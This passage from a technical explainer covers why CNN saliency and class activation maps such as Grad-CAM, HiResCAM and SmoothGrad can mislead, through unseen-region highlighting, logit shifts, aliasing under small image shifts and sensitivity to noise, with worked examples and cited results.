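To put something worth highlighting in the unseen strip, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two datasets, both with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photo to the bottom 54 rows of another photo of the same class, which left an obvious seam. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to draw one animal on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the result so that the lower animal was mostly in the unseen strip.

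They then enlarged each saliency map $\Lambda$ to 224 by 224 pixels and measured how much of it lay in the strip:

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{rows }171\text{–}224} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared values. A map that kept out of the strip would get 0, and one with the same value everywhere would get 0.49. Here are the averages, multiplied by 100:

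| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted the strip to some extent. Gradients are not the cause, since Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use them. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and records the effect on the score, and Ablation-CAM removes each channel in turn. Both still apply one weight per channel to all 196 cells. EigenCAM, which uses the dominant pattern in the feature maps regardless of class, did slightly worse than a uniform map would.

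The squares in the measure make Grad-CAM's error look larger than it is. A value of 0.227 means that about 5 percent of the map's squared values lie in the strip, so most of the colour was elsewhere. But the results varied a lot between images (the standard deviation was 13.4), and the measure counts only the bottom 54 pixel rows, even though nine of the 14 rows of cells had no connection to the output.

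HiResCAM gave the blocked cells zeros because the gradients there are zero. It identified the right cells here, but enlarging its maps caused a different fault by putting those cells' evidence in too small an area. The enlarged maps were blank from row 89 down, which is 61 percent of the image, although pixels as far down as row 170 could affect the score through the receptive fields of cells further up.

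The hard block is artificial, and ordinary networks rarely ignore a region completely. The experiment is also weak evidence about a standard ResNet, where pooling gives all cells of a channel the same weight. But it shows that, for networks like VGG, a map can highlight an object that did not count towards the score.

### What the theorem proves

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM highlights unseen areas in a simplified network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled map to zero and draw the filters and all other weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at any cell is at least

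$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2$$

where $m$ is the patch of the image under the filter, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the feature map before and after pooling. What matters is that the bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and that it doesn't depend on whether the patch is in the visible half.

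With random weights, the weighted sum of channels at an active cell is as likely to be positive as negative. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average is above zero. The same channel weights apply at every cell, so this also happens in the unseen half.

The theorem covers only an untrained network with one linear layer, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research in which networks stay close to their initial weights during training under certain conditions. The only trained network they tested was the blocked VGG, on 200 images.

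### Two copies of the same object

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same error with a different setup. They arranged four photos in a 2 by 2 grid, ran each through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier. The photos at the top left and bottom right showed the same class. Grad-CAM marked both, although only the top left one could affect the score being explained.

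Rao and colleagues tested ResNet152 as well as VGG19. Grad-CAM normally works well on a ResNet, but each classifier in this test pooled over only one photo, so the gradients were zero in the other three. Because Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, it gave the unused photos the same channel weights as the used one. Layer-CAM, which weights each cell by its own gradient, did not have this problem.

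Grad-CAM highlights the unused copy because it activates the same channels as the copy the model used. If a Grad-CAM map marks both dogs in a photo, that is weak evidence that the model used both, unless Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map for that network.

### Identical predictions, different maps

A class activation map can be ambiguous even when its weights are correct for the class score. A softmax classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the prediction. Oh and Noh (2025) show in *Beyond Softmax* that raising a channel's weight by the same amount for all classes leaves the probabilities unchanged but brightens every class's map where that channel is active.

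The toy network from earlier has a 2 by 2 grid and two channels. Channel 1 has the value 4 in the top left cell, and channel 2 has the value 2 in both bottom cells. Now add a second class, "dog", and compare two versions of the final layer:

| | Original | Channel 2 weights raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for "cat" | 3, −1 | 3, 4 |
| Weights for "dog" | 1, 0 | 1, 5 |
| Scores for "cat" and "dog" | 2, 1 | 7, 6 |
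| Probability of "cat" | 73% | 73% |
| "Cat" map (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) | 12, 0, −2, −2 | 12, 0, 8, 8 |
| "Cat" map minus "dog" map | 8, 0, −2, −2 | 8, 0, −2, −2 |

In the original network, the bottom cells count against "cat" and a heatmap would leave them blank. In the altered network, they are two thirds as bright as the peak, even though both networks give the same probabilities for every image. Oh and Noh call the change in brightness an "additive logit shift" (a logit is a raw class score) and the change of sign "sign collapse".

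The argument also applies to pixel gradients and HiResCAM. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) had already pointed this out for pixel gradients. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) shows that one can add the same arbitrary map to every class's HiResCAM map without changing the probabilities. This is consistent with Draelos and Carin's proof, because HiResCAM does correctly break down the "cat" score, but that score alone doesn't determine the prediction.

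Setpal and Liu's solution is to subtract one class's map from another's, as in the last row of the table. Whatever was added to both cancels out. If $C^{c,c'}$ is the HiResCAM map for class $c$ minus the one for class $c'$, and the final layer has no biases, the differences also determine the probability of class $c$:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sum_{c'} \exp\!\big(-\sum_{i,j} C^{c,c'}_{ij}\big)}$$

Such a map shows why the model preferred a cat to a dog, which may not be what a user wants to know if both animals are in the picture. It also does not show what percentage of the final probability came from each cell. *CAPE* (2024) explains that the probability cannot be divided among the cells in a simple way, because the softmax of an average differs from the average of softmaxes.

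The ambiguity appears to matter little for ordinary ImageNet networks. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) replaced the class score in Grad-CAM with the score minus the average of all other scores, and on these networks the new maps matched those of Grad-CAM. This makes sense because each step of plain gradient descent on the softmax loss changes a channel's weights for the different classes by amounts that add up to zero. The average weight therefore stays where random initialisation put it, usually near zero. An arbitrary shift like the 5 in the table is possible, but training does not tend to produce one.

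*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) compares maps for the two most likely classes of an image. Maps computed from the raw scores looked much alike for both classes, while those computed from the softmax probabilities, which depend on the differences between class scores, were almost complementary. A raw-score map can therefore show reasonably well what supports "husky" but still be a poor guide to why the model didn't choose "wolf".

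### A second branch for the heatmap

Oh and Noh propose computing the heatmap from a different set of outputs. They copy the network's classification head, give the copy fresh weights and train it to predict, separately for each class, whether the image belongs to it. A sigmoid function turns each class's score into a probability without reference to the other classes. Adding 5 to a score of 0 raises that probability from 50 to 99 percent, so a shift in the scores now changes the training loss. The rest of the network and the original softmax head stay frozen. The softmax head still determines the class, and the sigmoid branch supplies the channel weights for the map, with negative weights set to zero.

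They tested the maps on bird and car photos by multiplying each photo by its heatmap and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. With CAM on a ResNet-50, the average drop shrank from 44.2 to 13.9 percent for birds and from 48.9 to 3.8 percent for cars. The drop shrank in 17 of 20 combinations of method, network and dataset. The three exceptions all used VGG-16, including CAM on cars, where the drop grew from 31.5 to 43.6 percent.

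The gains were smaller when the task was to name the object in an ImageNet photo and draw a box around it:

| Network and method | Original head (% correct) | Sigmoid branch (% correct) | Sigmoid branch, negative weights kept (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 43.1 | 43.1 | 40.1 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 37.0 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 47.7 | 49.4 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 41.1 | 40.3 | 41.1 |

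With CAM, the sigmoid branch did worse than the original head until Oh and Noh removed the negative weights. They didn't try removing negative weights from the original head, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the sigmoid. Grad-CAM on VGG-16 is the clearest evidence for the sigmoid branch, since it gained six points even with the negative weights left in.

The sigmoid branch is a new classifier that shares the old one's features, and its heatmap shows which features the new classifier relies on. The prediction still comes from the softmax head, which may weight those features differently. The new heatmap can therefore locate objects better but be less faithful to the prediction. Subtracting class maps avoids this problem because it uses the softmax head's original weights.

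### Why a finer grid doesn't help

Taking a Grad-CAM map from an earlier layer with more cells may not reduce these errors, because it tends to make the channel weights worse. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, each channel's weight is an average of 49 gradients, one per cell, which are all equal. In the first group of layers, it is an average of 3,136 gradients. These can differ from cell to cell because many layers follow, but each channel still has only one weight for the whole image.

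Rao and colleagues measured the effect on seven networks by checking what share of a map's positive values fell on the correct photo in a grid. Grad-CAM did poorly at every depth except near the final layer. HiResCAM avoids the averaging error at any depth because it multiplies activations and gradients cell by cell, but it also did poorly in early layers. Rao and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients, and Draelos and Carin's guarantee doesn't apply in those layers. At the input, HiResCAM becomes the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, so its map has the full resolution of the image and much of the noise of a pixel-gradient map.

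## Why a small shift of the image can move the marked region

If a camera turns slightly and a dog appears 4 pixels further to the right, the heatmap for "dog" should move 4 pixels to the right too. This property is shift equivariance. Write $T_d$ for the operation that moves a picture by $d$ pixels, and $M(x)$ for the enlarged saliency map of image $x$. The map is shift equivariant if, for every $d$,

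$$M(T_d\,x) = T_d\,M(x)$$

A class score should instead be shift-invariant, meaning that it doesn't change when the image shifts. A map that stayed the same would be wrong, because it would still mark the spot that the dog has left. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) draws the same distinction between classifiers and object detectors, whose output includes a position and so has to shift with the input.

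A real shift also brings in new scenery on one side and pushes some out on the other, which can legitimately change both the score and the map. Many researchers avoid this by shifting images circularly, so that pixels pushed off the right edge reappear on the left. This allows exact comparisons but creates an unnatural seam in the image.

### What striding does to a shifted image

When an image moves by one pixel, a filter applied at every position gives the same responses, shifted by one pixel, except near the border. Layers that skip positions don't preserve the responses in this way. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, splits max pooling into two steps. The layer first takes the maximum in a window at every position, which is harmless, and then causes the problem by keeping only every second result.

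Max pooling with a window of two and a stride of two turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves circularly by one pixel, the same layer gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is not a shifted copy of the first output. The two outputs also have different averages (0.5 and 1), so a network that ends in global average pooling could give the two rows different scores.

A shift of two pixels moves the output by exactly one cell, because the windows cover the same pairs as before. Each further halving of the grid doubles the shift required. In a network with a total stride of 32, the last feature maps are certain to move correctly only if the image shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels in both directions. Only one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts meets this condition.

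Research on this problem grew rapidly in 2019 with Zhang's paper and Azulay and Weiss's *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* According to *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021), Azulay and Weiss found that moving an image by a single pixel could severely change the confidence of VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2. Zhang examined how shifting the image affected the feature maps at each layer of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photos. Up to the first subsampling step, the feature maps moved exactly with the image. After that step they did so only for shifts of an even number of pixels, after the second only for multiples of four, and so on.

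Subsampling doesn't always destroy information about the shift. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a ramp, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which pooling turns into 1, 3, 5, or into 2, 4, 6 after a shift of one pixel. Equivariance fails if the two outputs are compared cell by cell, but 2 lies halfway between 1 and 3, so the second output is the first one read half a cell further along. *Tiling and Stitching Segmentation Output for Remote Sensing* (2018) describes the general rule that a shift smaller than the stride becomes a fractional shift of the output grid. Interpolation can recover that fraction if the values change smoothly from cell to cell, but not in Zhang's row of zeros and ones.

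### A 4-pixel move and a 32-pixel jump

Suppose a heatmap has cells centred at pixels 16, 48, 80 and so on. Each cell's response is 1 when the object is at its centre and falls linearly to zero at a distance of 32 pixels. An object at pixel 62 is 14 pixels from the cell at 48, which responds with 1 − 14/32 = 0.5625, and 18 pixels from the cell at 80, which responds with 0.4375. If the object moves 4 pixels to 66, these two values swap, and the peak of the heatmap jumps from 48 to 80, eight times as far as the object moved.

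The information about the object's true position is still in the map. The centre of mass, which is the average of the cell positions weighted by their scores, is 0.5625 × 48 + 0.4375 × 80 = 62 before the move and 66 after it. How far the marked region appears to move therefore depends on how one reads the map. Many tools keep only the pixels above some fraction of the maximum. With ordinary linear interpolation between the cells, the example gives:

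| What one reads off the map | Object at 62 | Object at 66 | Movement (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 48 | 80 | 32 |
| Pixels above 95% of the maximum | 46 to 55 | 73 to 82 | 26 |
| Pixels above 80% of the maximum | 42 to 77 | 51 to 86 | 10 |
| Pixels above 50% of the maximum | 32 to 91 | 37 to 96 | 5 |
| Centre of mass | 62 | 66 | 4 |

At the 95 percent threshold, the two marked strips don't overlap and neither contains the object. A lower threshold marks a region that moves less but is much wider.

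The two cells add up to 1 both before and after the move, so a network that pools over its cells would compute exactly the same score. In other words, the prediction can be perfectly stable while the peak jumps by a whole cell. (The half-block offset that uneven padding causes in ResNets is a separate error. It displaces the map by the same amount wherever the object is, so it doesn't break equivariance.)

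The centre of mass is less reliable than it appears in the table. It is exact here because the response reaches exactly one stride, so one cell's value rises by as much as its neighbour's falls. If the response reached only 24 pixels, the centre of mass would move from 60 to 68, twice as far as the object. If the picture contains two objects, the centre of mass lies somewhere between them, possibly where there is no object.

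### Near ties between distant cells

The peak can also jump much further than one cell. For example, the same detector might be applied to an image with two equally convincing dogs, at pixels 50 and 173. The nearest cells, at 48 and 176, respond with 0.94 and 0.91, so the map peaks at the dog on the left. If the image shifts 2 pixels to the right, the responses become 0.88 and 0.97, and the peak jumps 128 pixels to the dog on the right.

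If an image contains two dogs with nearly equal saliency scores, a small shift can move the peak from one dog to the other while hardly changing anything in the network. Both dogs contribute to the output before and after the shift, but the peak marks only the one with the higher score. Such near ties can also occur in fine maps. A coarse grid adds another cause, because an object's score rises and falls with its distance from the nearest cell centre. The full heatmap shows two bright patches in both versions, but someone who records only the peak, or draws a box around the highest few percent of pixels, will wrongly conclude that the model now relies on the other dog.

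### Objects that fall between the cells

So far the detector's response has been wide enough for the grid. If it reaches only 12 pixels in each direction, the cell at 48 covers positions from 36 to 60 and the cell at 80 covers positions from 68 to 92. An object at pixel 62 or 66 is in the gap between them and does not appear on the map. At pixel 70, the cell at 80 detects it weakly, with a response of 0.17. This is aliasing, the distortion that occurs when samples are too far apart to represent the detail between them.

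Complete disappearance is probably rare in practice. In VGG-16, for example, the pixels that influence a last-layer cell typically spread over several blocks. But individual channels may respond to small patterns near the cell's centre, and milder aliasing can make even the class score depend on the object's position. With a reach of 24 pixels, the summed response to one object varies between 1 when it sits on a cell centre and 0.67 when it sits halfway between two.

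Rescaling each map to its own maximum hides these changes. The object at 70, with a response of 0.17, then looks as bright as an object at 80 with a response of 1. When the object is at 62 and its own cells are blank, the strongest remaining response might be 0.02, to a bush on the other side of the picture, and rescaling turns that into solid red. Someone comparing the two heatmaps would think the model had switched from the object to the bush.

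In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) encountered the rescaling problem with heatmaps for diseased and damaged barley grains. They divide all maps from one method by the 99th percentile over the whole set of maps, so that a weak map looks weak. Dividing by a common value also works for a series of shifted copies of one picture.

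### Shifts of half a pixel

Objects in front of a camera don't move by whole pixels, and when the image shifts by less than a pixel, even an ordinary convolutional layer with a stride of one can fail to shift its output to match. *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* (2022) illustrates this with a sharp edge that a four-pixel camera records as 0, 0, 1, 1, and a small edge detector that responds to it. If the scene moves by half a pixel, the camera records the edge as two half-steps (0, 0, 0.5, 1), and the same detector outputs zero everywhere.

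Other layers also contribute. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025), in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that when ReLU cuts off negative values, it adds detail too fine for the grid, which then appears in the feature map as a false coarser pattern. They also used real feature maps from a ResNet-18 to test whether the output of normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network, shifts by the same amount as the input. Batch normalisation, the kind that ResNets use, passed for both whole-pixel and fractional shifts. The kind in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was exact for whole-pixel shifts, but its error for fractional shifts was almost 2,000 times as large as batch normalisation's. That error was still small, at 0.002, where 0 means perfect agreement.

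### Blurring before subsampling

Engineers have long prevented aliasing by blurring a signal before discarding samples, so that the remaining samples can represent it. Zhang inserted such a blur between the two steps of max pooling. For the row of zeros and ones, the dense maximum is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Replacing each value by a weighted average of itself (one half) and its two neighbours (one quarter each) and then keeping every second result gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1. For the shifted row, the same steps give 0.75 four times. The two outputs are still not shifted copies of each other, but they are much closer than before, and both now average 0.75.

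On CIFAR-10, the standard VGG network gave two randomly shifted copies of a photo the same label 88.1 percent of the time. Adding a five-wide blur raised this to 96.3 percent. Training on shifted photos without the blur gave 96.6 percent, and combining the two gave 98.4 percent. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the blur raised consistency by up to 2.1 percentage points. It also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information.

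Training on shifted copies of images is the easiest remedy because it doesn't change the network's design, but the network may not generalise what it learned. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) studied training on transformed copies, mostly rotated ones, and found that it usually makes a network's internal features more consistent but doesn't guarantee it.

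Blurring reduces a heatmap's spatial resolution. A detector with a reach of 12 pixels misses objects that fall between cells 32 pixels apart. A blur that widens its reach to 32 pixels recovers them, but it may also merge two objects that the narrower detector could have separated. Keeping every position instead of subsampling would preserve both equivariance and detail, but the last feature map of a ResNet-50 would then have 224 × 224 cells instead of 7 × 7. That is 1,024 times as many, and would require correspondingly more computation and memory.

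### Letting the sampling grid follow the image

Chaman and Dokmanić introduced adaptive polyphase sampling, which still subsamples but chooses which samples to keep. With a stride of two in both directions, a layer can keep the even or odd rows and the even or odd columns, giving four possible grids. The method computes all four and keeps the one with the most energy, meaning the largest values overall. When the image moves by one pixel, the same values appear on a different grid, and the layer selects that one instead. The prediction therefore stays exactly the same for whole-pixel circular shifts.

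A heatmap doesn't automatically benefit when the network selects a grid that moves with the image. If the image moves by 4 pixels, the selected grid also moves by 4 pixels, and the cell scores stay the same. Ordinary heatmap software treats the cell positions as fixed, so it would draw the map where it was before or a whole cell further on. To place the map correctly, the software would have to record which grid each layer selected and add up the offsets, which can total as much as 31 pixels in a network with a stride of 32.

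Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) go further in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*. Their layer summarises a feature map with a set of smooth wave-like patterns, positioned relative to the map's strongest point. They prove that the summary stays the same however far the map is shifted circularly, and report 100 percent consistent classifications on three sets of small images. This suits a classifier, but a class activation map built on such a summary would stay still when the object moves, unless the software also stored the position of the strongest point and shifted the map back.

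### Alias-free layers and what they cost

Vision transformers have a similar problem. Their patches are at fixed positions, so a shift changes the contents of every patch, and the network usually labels each patch with its place in the grid. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned a transformer called XCiT to remove these sources of error. They replaced the strided steps at the input with dense ones, followed by a filter that removes all detail too fine for the next grid. They enlarged the feature map before each activation function, then filtered out the excess detail and shrank the map afterwards. They also dropped the position labels.

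They then moved ImageNet photos circularly by random distances and counted how often the prediction stayed the same:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Same prediction after a whole-pixel shift (%) | Same prediction after a half-pixel shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano, standard | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 |
| XCiT-Nano, adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
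| XCiT-Small, standard | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| XCiT-Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

The standard small network changed its prediction for about one photo in twelve after a whole-pixel shift, and the alias-free version for one in 200. Adaptive sampling kept every prediction the same after whole-pixel shifts but was much less stable after half-pixel shifts, because it can only move the sampling grid by whole pixels. Michaeli and Soudry also searched for the most harmful shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction. This shift lowered the standard network's accuracy from 82.0 to 70.9 percent and the alias-free network's from 81.8 to 81.3 percent. The alias-free network was also the most robust when they cropped photos at slightly different positions, which is closer to real camera movement.

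The alias-free form is slower to train. On the same eight graphics processors, training the small network took 69 hours in its standard form, 98 hours with adaptive sampling and 487 hours in the alias-free form. Most of the extra time goes into the enlarging and filtering.

Simpler changes to a network help with large shifts, but its accuracy still depends slightly on where the image falls on the sampling grid. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) added global average pooling at several depths of VGG-16, so that its classifier depended less on where features were. This reduced the average loss of accuracy from 0.09 to 0.05 when they moved ImageNet photos by up to 50 pixels. In a smaller experiment, they moved handwritten digits and tested a simple network with pooling windows 2, 3 or 4 pixels wide.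 Its accuracy peaked at every multiple of 2, 3 or 4 pixels respectively, as expected from the strides. The modified VGG-16 also showed faint periodic bands when tested on the digits. At one image size, it lost at most about 0.04 in accuracy, while the unmodified network sometimes lost nearly all of its accuracy.

### From predictions to maps

All of these numbers describe predictions, and the worked example shows why they can't replace a measurement of the map. Feature maps give more direct evidence, because in a network that ends in global average pooling, a class activation map is a sum of feature maps with fixed weights, so it moves correctly if they do. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023), from the same research group as the transformer, moved images by half a pixel, enlarged the output of every layer to the size of the input and compared the results. In its alias-free version of ConvNeXt, the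 difference was negligible at every layer.

Even an alias-free network needs a suitable method for enlarging its saliency map. With bilinear interpolation, the peak would still jump from one cell centre to the next as the image shifts. Alias-free designs are based on a smoother interpolation from signal processing, which can place the peak between cells.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, measured saliency maps directly. For a set $G$ of shifts, their equivariance score is the average similarity between the map of the shifted image and the shifted map of the original:

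$$\mathrm{Equiv}(M, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{d \in G} \cos\big(M(T_d\,x),\; T_d\,M(x)\big)$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps are identical up to overall brightness. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that pixel gradients get a score of 1 if the model's output is exactly the same for every shifted copy of every image. Integrated gradients do too, provided that shifting the baseline image leaves it unchanged, as it does a plain black one. Methods that compare the image with random baselines have no such guarantee. They scored below 1 on photos of clothing, which were tested with all 100 combinations of ten horizontal and ten vertical circular shifts.

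The guarantee fails quickly when the invariance is only approximate. Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced a network's global pooling with a layer that has separate weights for each position, and trained the network on shifted images. Its predictions were again almost invariant, but the equivariance of its saliency maps dropped substantially. They also tested a different network with rotated and mirrored images. Throughout training, its predictions for an image and its rotated or mirrored copies stayed nearly identical, while the gradients became inconsistent. This is possible because a function's slope can change much more than its value. For example, adding 0.01 sin(100x) to a function of one variable changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. A model can therefore score 99 percent on a test of prediction consistency and still have pixel-gradient maps that don't follow the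 image.

Their proofs and examples concern pixel-level maps. For class activation maps, comparable figures on small shifts are hard to find, even in work that trains networks to produce consistent maps. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on brain scans with a method that rewards agreement between the Grad-CAM map of a transformed scan and the transformed map of the original. The paper shows example maps but doesn't measure how well they agree, although it argues that researchers should directly evaluate the property they train for.

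The choice of measure would matter a lot for coarse maps. In the example with the object at 62 and 66, the cosine similarity between the new map and the correctly shifted old one is 0.99 because both are broad humps that mostly overlap, yet the new peak is 28 pixels from where it should be. A fine map made of isolated bright pixels could score close to zero if each were off by one pixel. A high score for Grad-CAM and a low one for pixel gradients would therefore partly reflect how blurred the maps are. A fair comparison would also report the displacement in pixels.

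Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, measure stability for flipped and rotated images rather than shifted ones. They search for the parts of the image that suffice for the prediction, and train the network to rely on corresponding parts after the image has been transformed. For a vision transformer, this raised their stability score from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. They avoid Grad-CAM because two Grad-CAM maps can agree even when the network has used different evidence. *DAVE* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and averages over slightly transformed copies of the image to remove whatever doesn't move consistently. With either approach, equivariance doesn't prove that a map is faithful, since a simple edge detector produces a map that follows every whole-pixel shift perfectly but contains no information about the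 classifier.

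## Why noise and tiny pixel changes can rewrite a map

Two photos taken a moment apart by a fixed camera differ only in sensor noise, yet their saliency maps can mark different places. Pixel-gradient maps are especially vulnerable because they record the slope of the class score. Where the score surface curves sharply, a small change to the pixels can change the slope's direction while barely changing the score.

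### How curvature changes the gradient

If $S$ is the class score and $\delta$ is a small change to the pixels of image $x$, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian. Its entries give the rate at which each pixel's gradient changes as each pixel changes.

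Suppose an image has two pixels with values between 0 and 1. The score for "dog" is 10, and the next best class scores 8. The gradient of the dog score is (3, 1), so the map marks the first pixel. The Hessian has −100 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If both pixels brighten by 0.02, about five grey levels out of 255, the gradient changes by (−2, 2) and becomes (1, 3). The map now marks the second pixel, although the dog score has risen by only 0.08. If both pixels darkened by 0.02 instead, the gradient would be (5, −1) and the map would still mark the first pixel, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

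ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere. The gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundary between regions. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, note that the linear region around an image typically ends before the nearest image with a different prediction. The gradient can therefore jump while the predicted class stays the same.

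Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, add that tiny changes accumulate over many pixels. Their simplest model, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, applies a curved function to a weighted sum of pixel values. If all 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image have weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1, changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by 3.9. If the signs of the changes are random, the sum typically moves by 0.01.

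This explains why a deliberate search can change a map far more than random noise can. But in such a simple model, all gradients grow or shrink by the same factor, so only the map's brightness changes. The highlighted area can move only if the network has at least two such sums with different weights.

### Measures of stability

Researchers compare the maps of the original and changed images in several ways:

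| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | The order of all pixels by importance | How far importance moved; shuffling among unimportant pixels counts as much as among important ones |
| Top-$k$ overlap | The share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that stay in the top $k$ | How far importance moved, and any change within or below the top $k$ |
| Movement of the centre of mass | The average pixel position, weighted by score | Changes that balance out, such as one patch splitting into two |
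| Maximum sensitivity | The largest change in the map for any image within a given distance | How common such a change is, and where on the map it occurs |

If a map is a thin bright outline and the outline moves by one pixel, the top-$k$ overlap can drop to zero even though the centre of mass moves only that far. The overlap can also drop to zero if a central patch splits into two, one on each side, but the centre of mass then stays in place.

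Maximum sensitivity is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le r} \lVert M(x+\delta) - M(x)\rVert$$

where $r$ is the largest change allowed. Nobody can try every nearby image, so a search yields only a lower bound. The value also doubles if all scores in the map double, so comparisons between methods require a common scale. And a map with the same value everywhere is perfectly stable by this measure.

### The early attacks on pixel-level maps

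Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photos on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They used three kinds of map: pixel gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which assigns credit by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image. As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by a fixed amount. They also searched, in up to 300 small steps, for changes that would distort the maps, keeping only altered images that still got the original prediction. One search lowered the scores of the map's top pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third shifted the map towards a chosen region.

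With random changes of 8 grey levels, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. Chance would give about 2 percent. The deliberate searches changed the maps far more. On a photo of a trailer truck, one search moved the marked region to a cloud above the truck while the prediction stayed the same.

The 30 percent figure overstates the effect of random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues write in their appendix that random changes altered local pockets of the maps but did not substantially alter their overall shape. They also found that movement of the centre of mass agreed best with what people perceived as a change. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack by that measure and by the others.

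None of the main tests used class activation maps, and SqueezeNet is an old, small network. The results show that someone with access to the network can move a pixel-level map almost at will, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary noise or Grad-CAM.

### Averaging over noisy copies

An obvious remedy is to compute the map many times, with different random noise added to the image, and average the results. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed this for pixel gradients:

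$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds noise of 5 to 20 percent of the pixel range to about 50 copies of the image, so each map takes about 50 times as much computation.

The score $2x_1 + x_2 + 0.02\sin(100x_2)$ shows how averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image helps. The sine term barely affects the score but makes the second pixel's gradient swing between −1 and 3. For a third of that pixel's possible values, its gradient exceeds the first pixel's constant 2, so the map ranks the second pixel higher, although the first has about twice the effect over its full range. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 removes the swings, leaving gradients of 2 and 1. With 50 noisy copies, the second pixel's average gradient still varies by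 about 0.2 from run to run, which is far too little to change the order.

The averaged map describes a blurred version of the score surface, so it can also lose details that the network uses. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) makes this criticism of Smooth Grad-CAM++, which applies the same averaging to class activation maps.

### What a certificate guarantees

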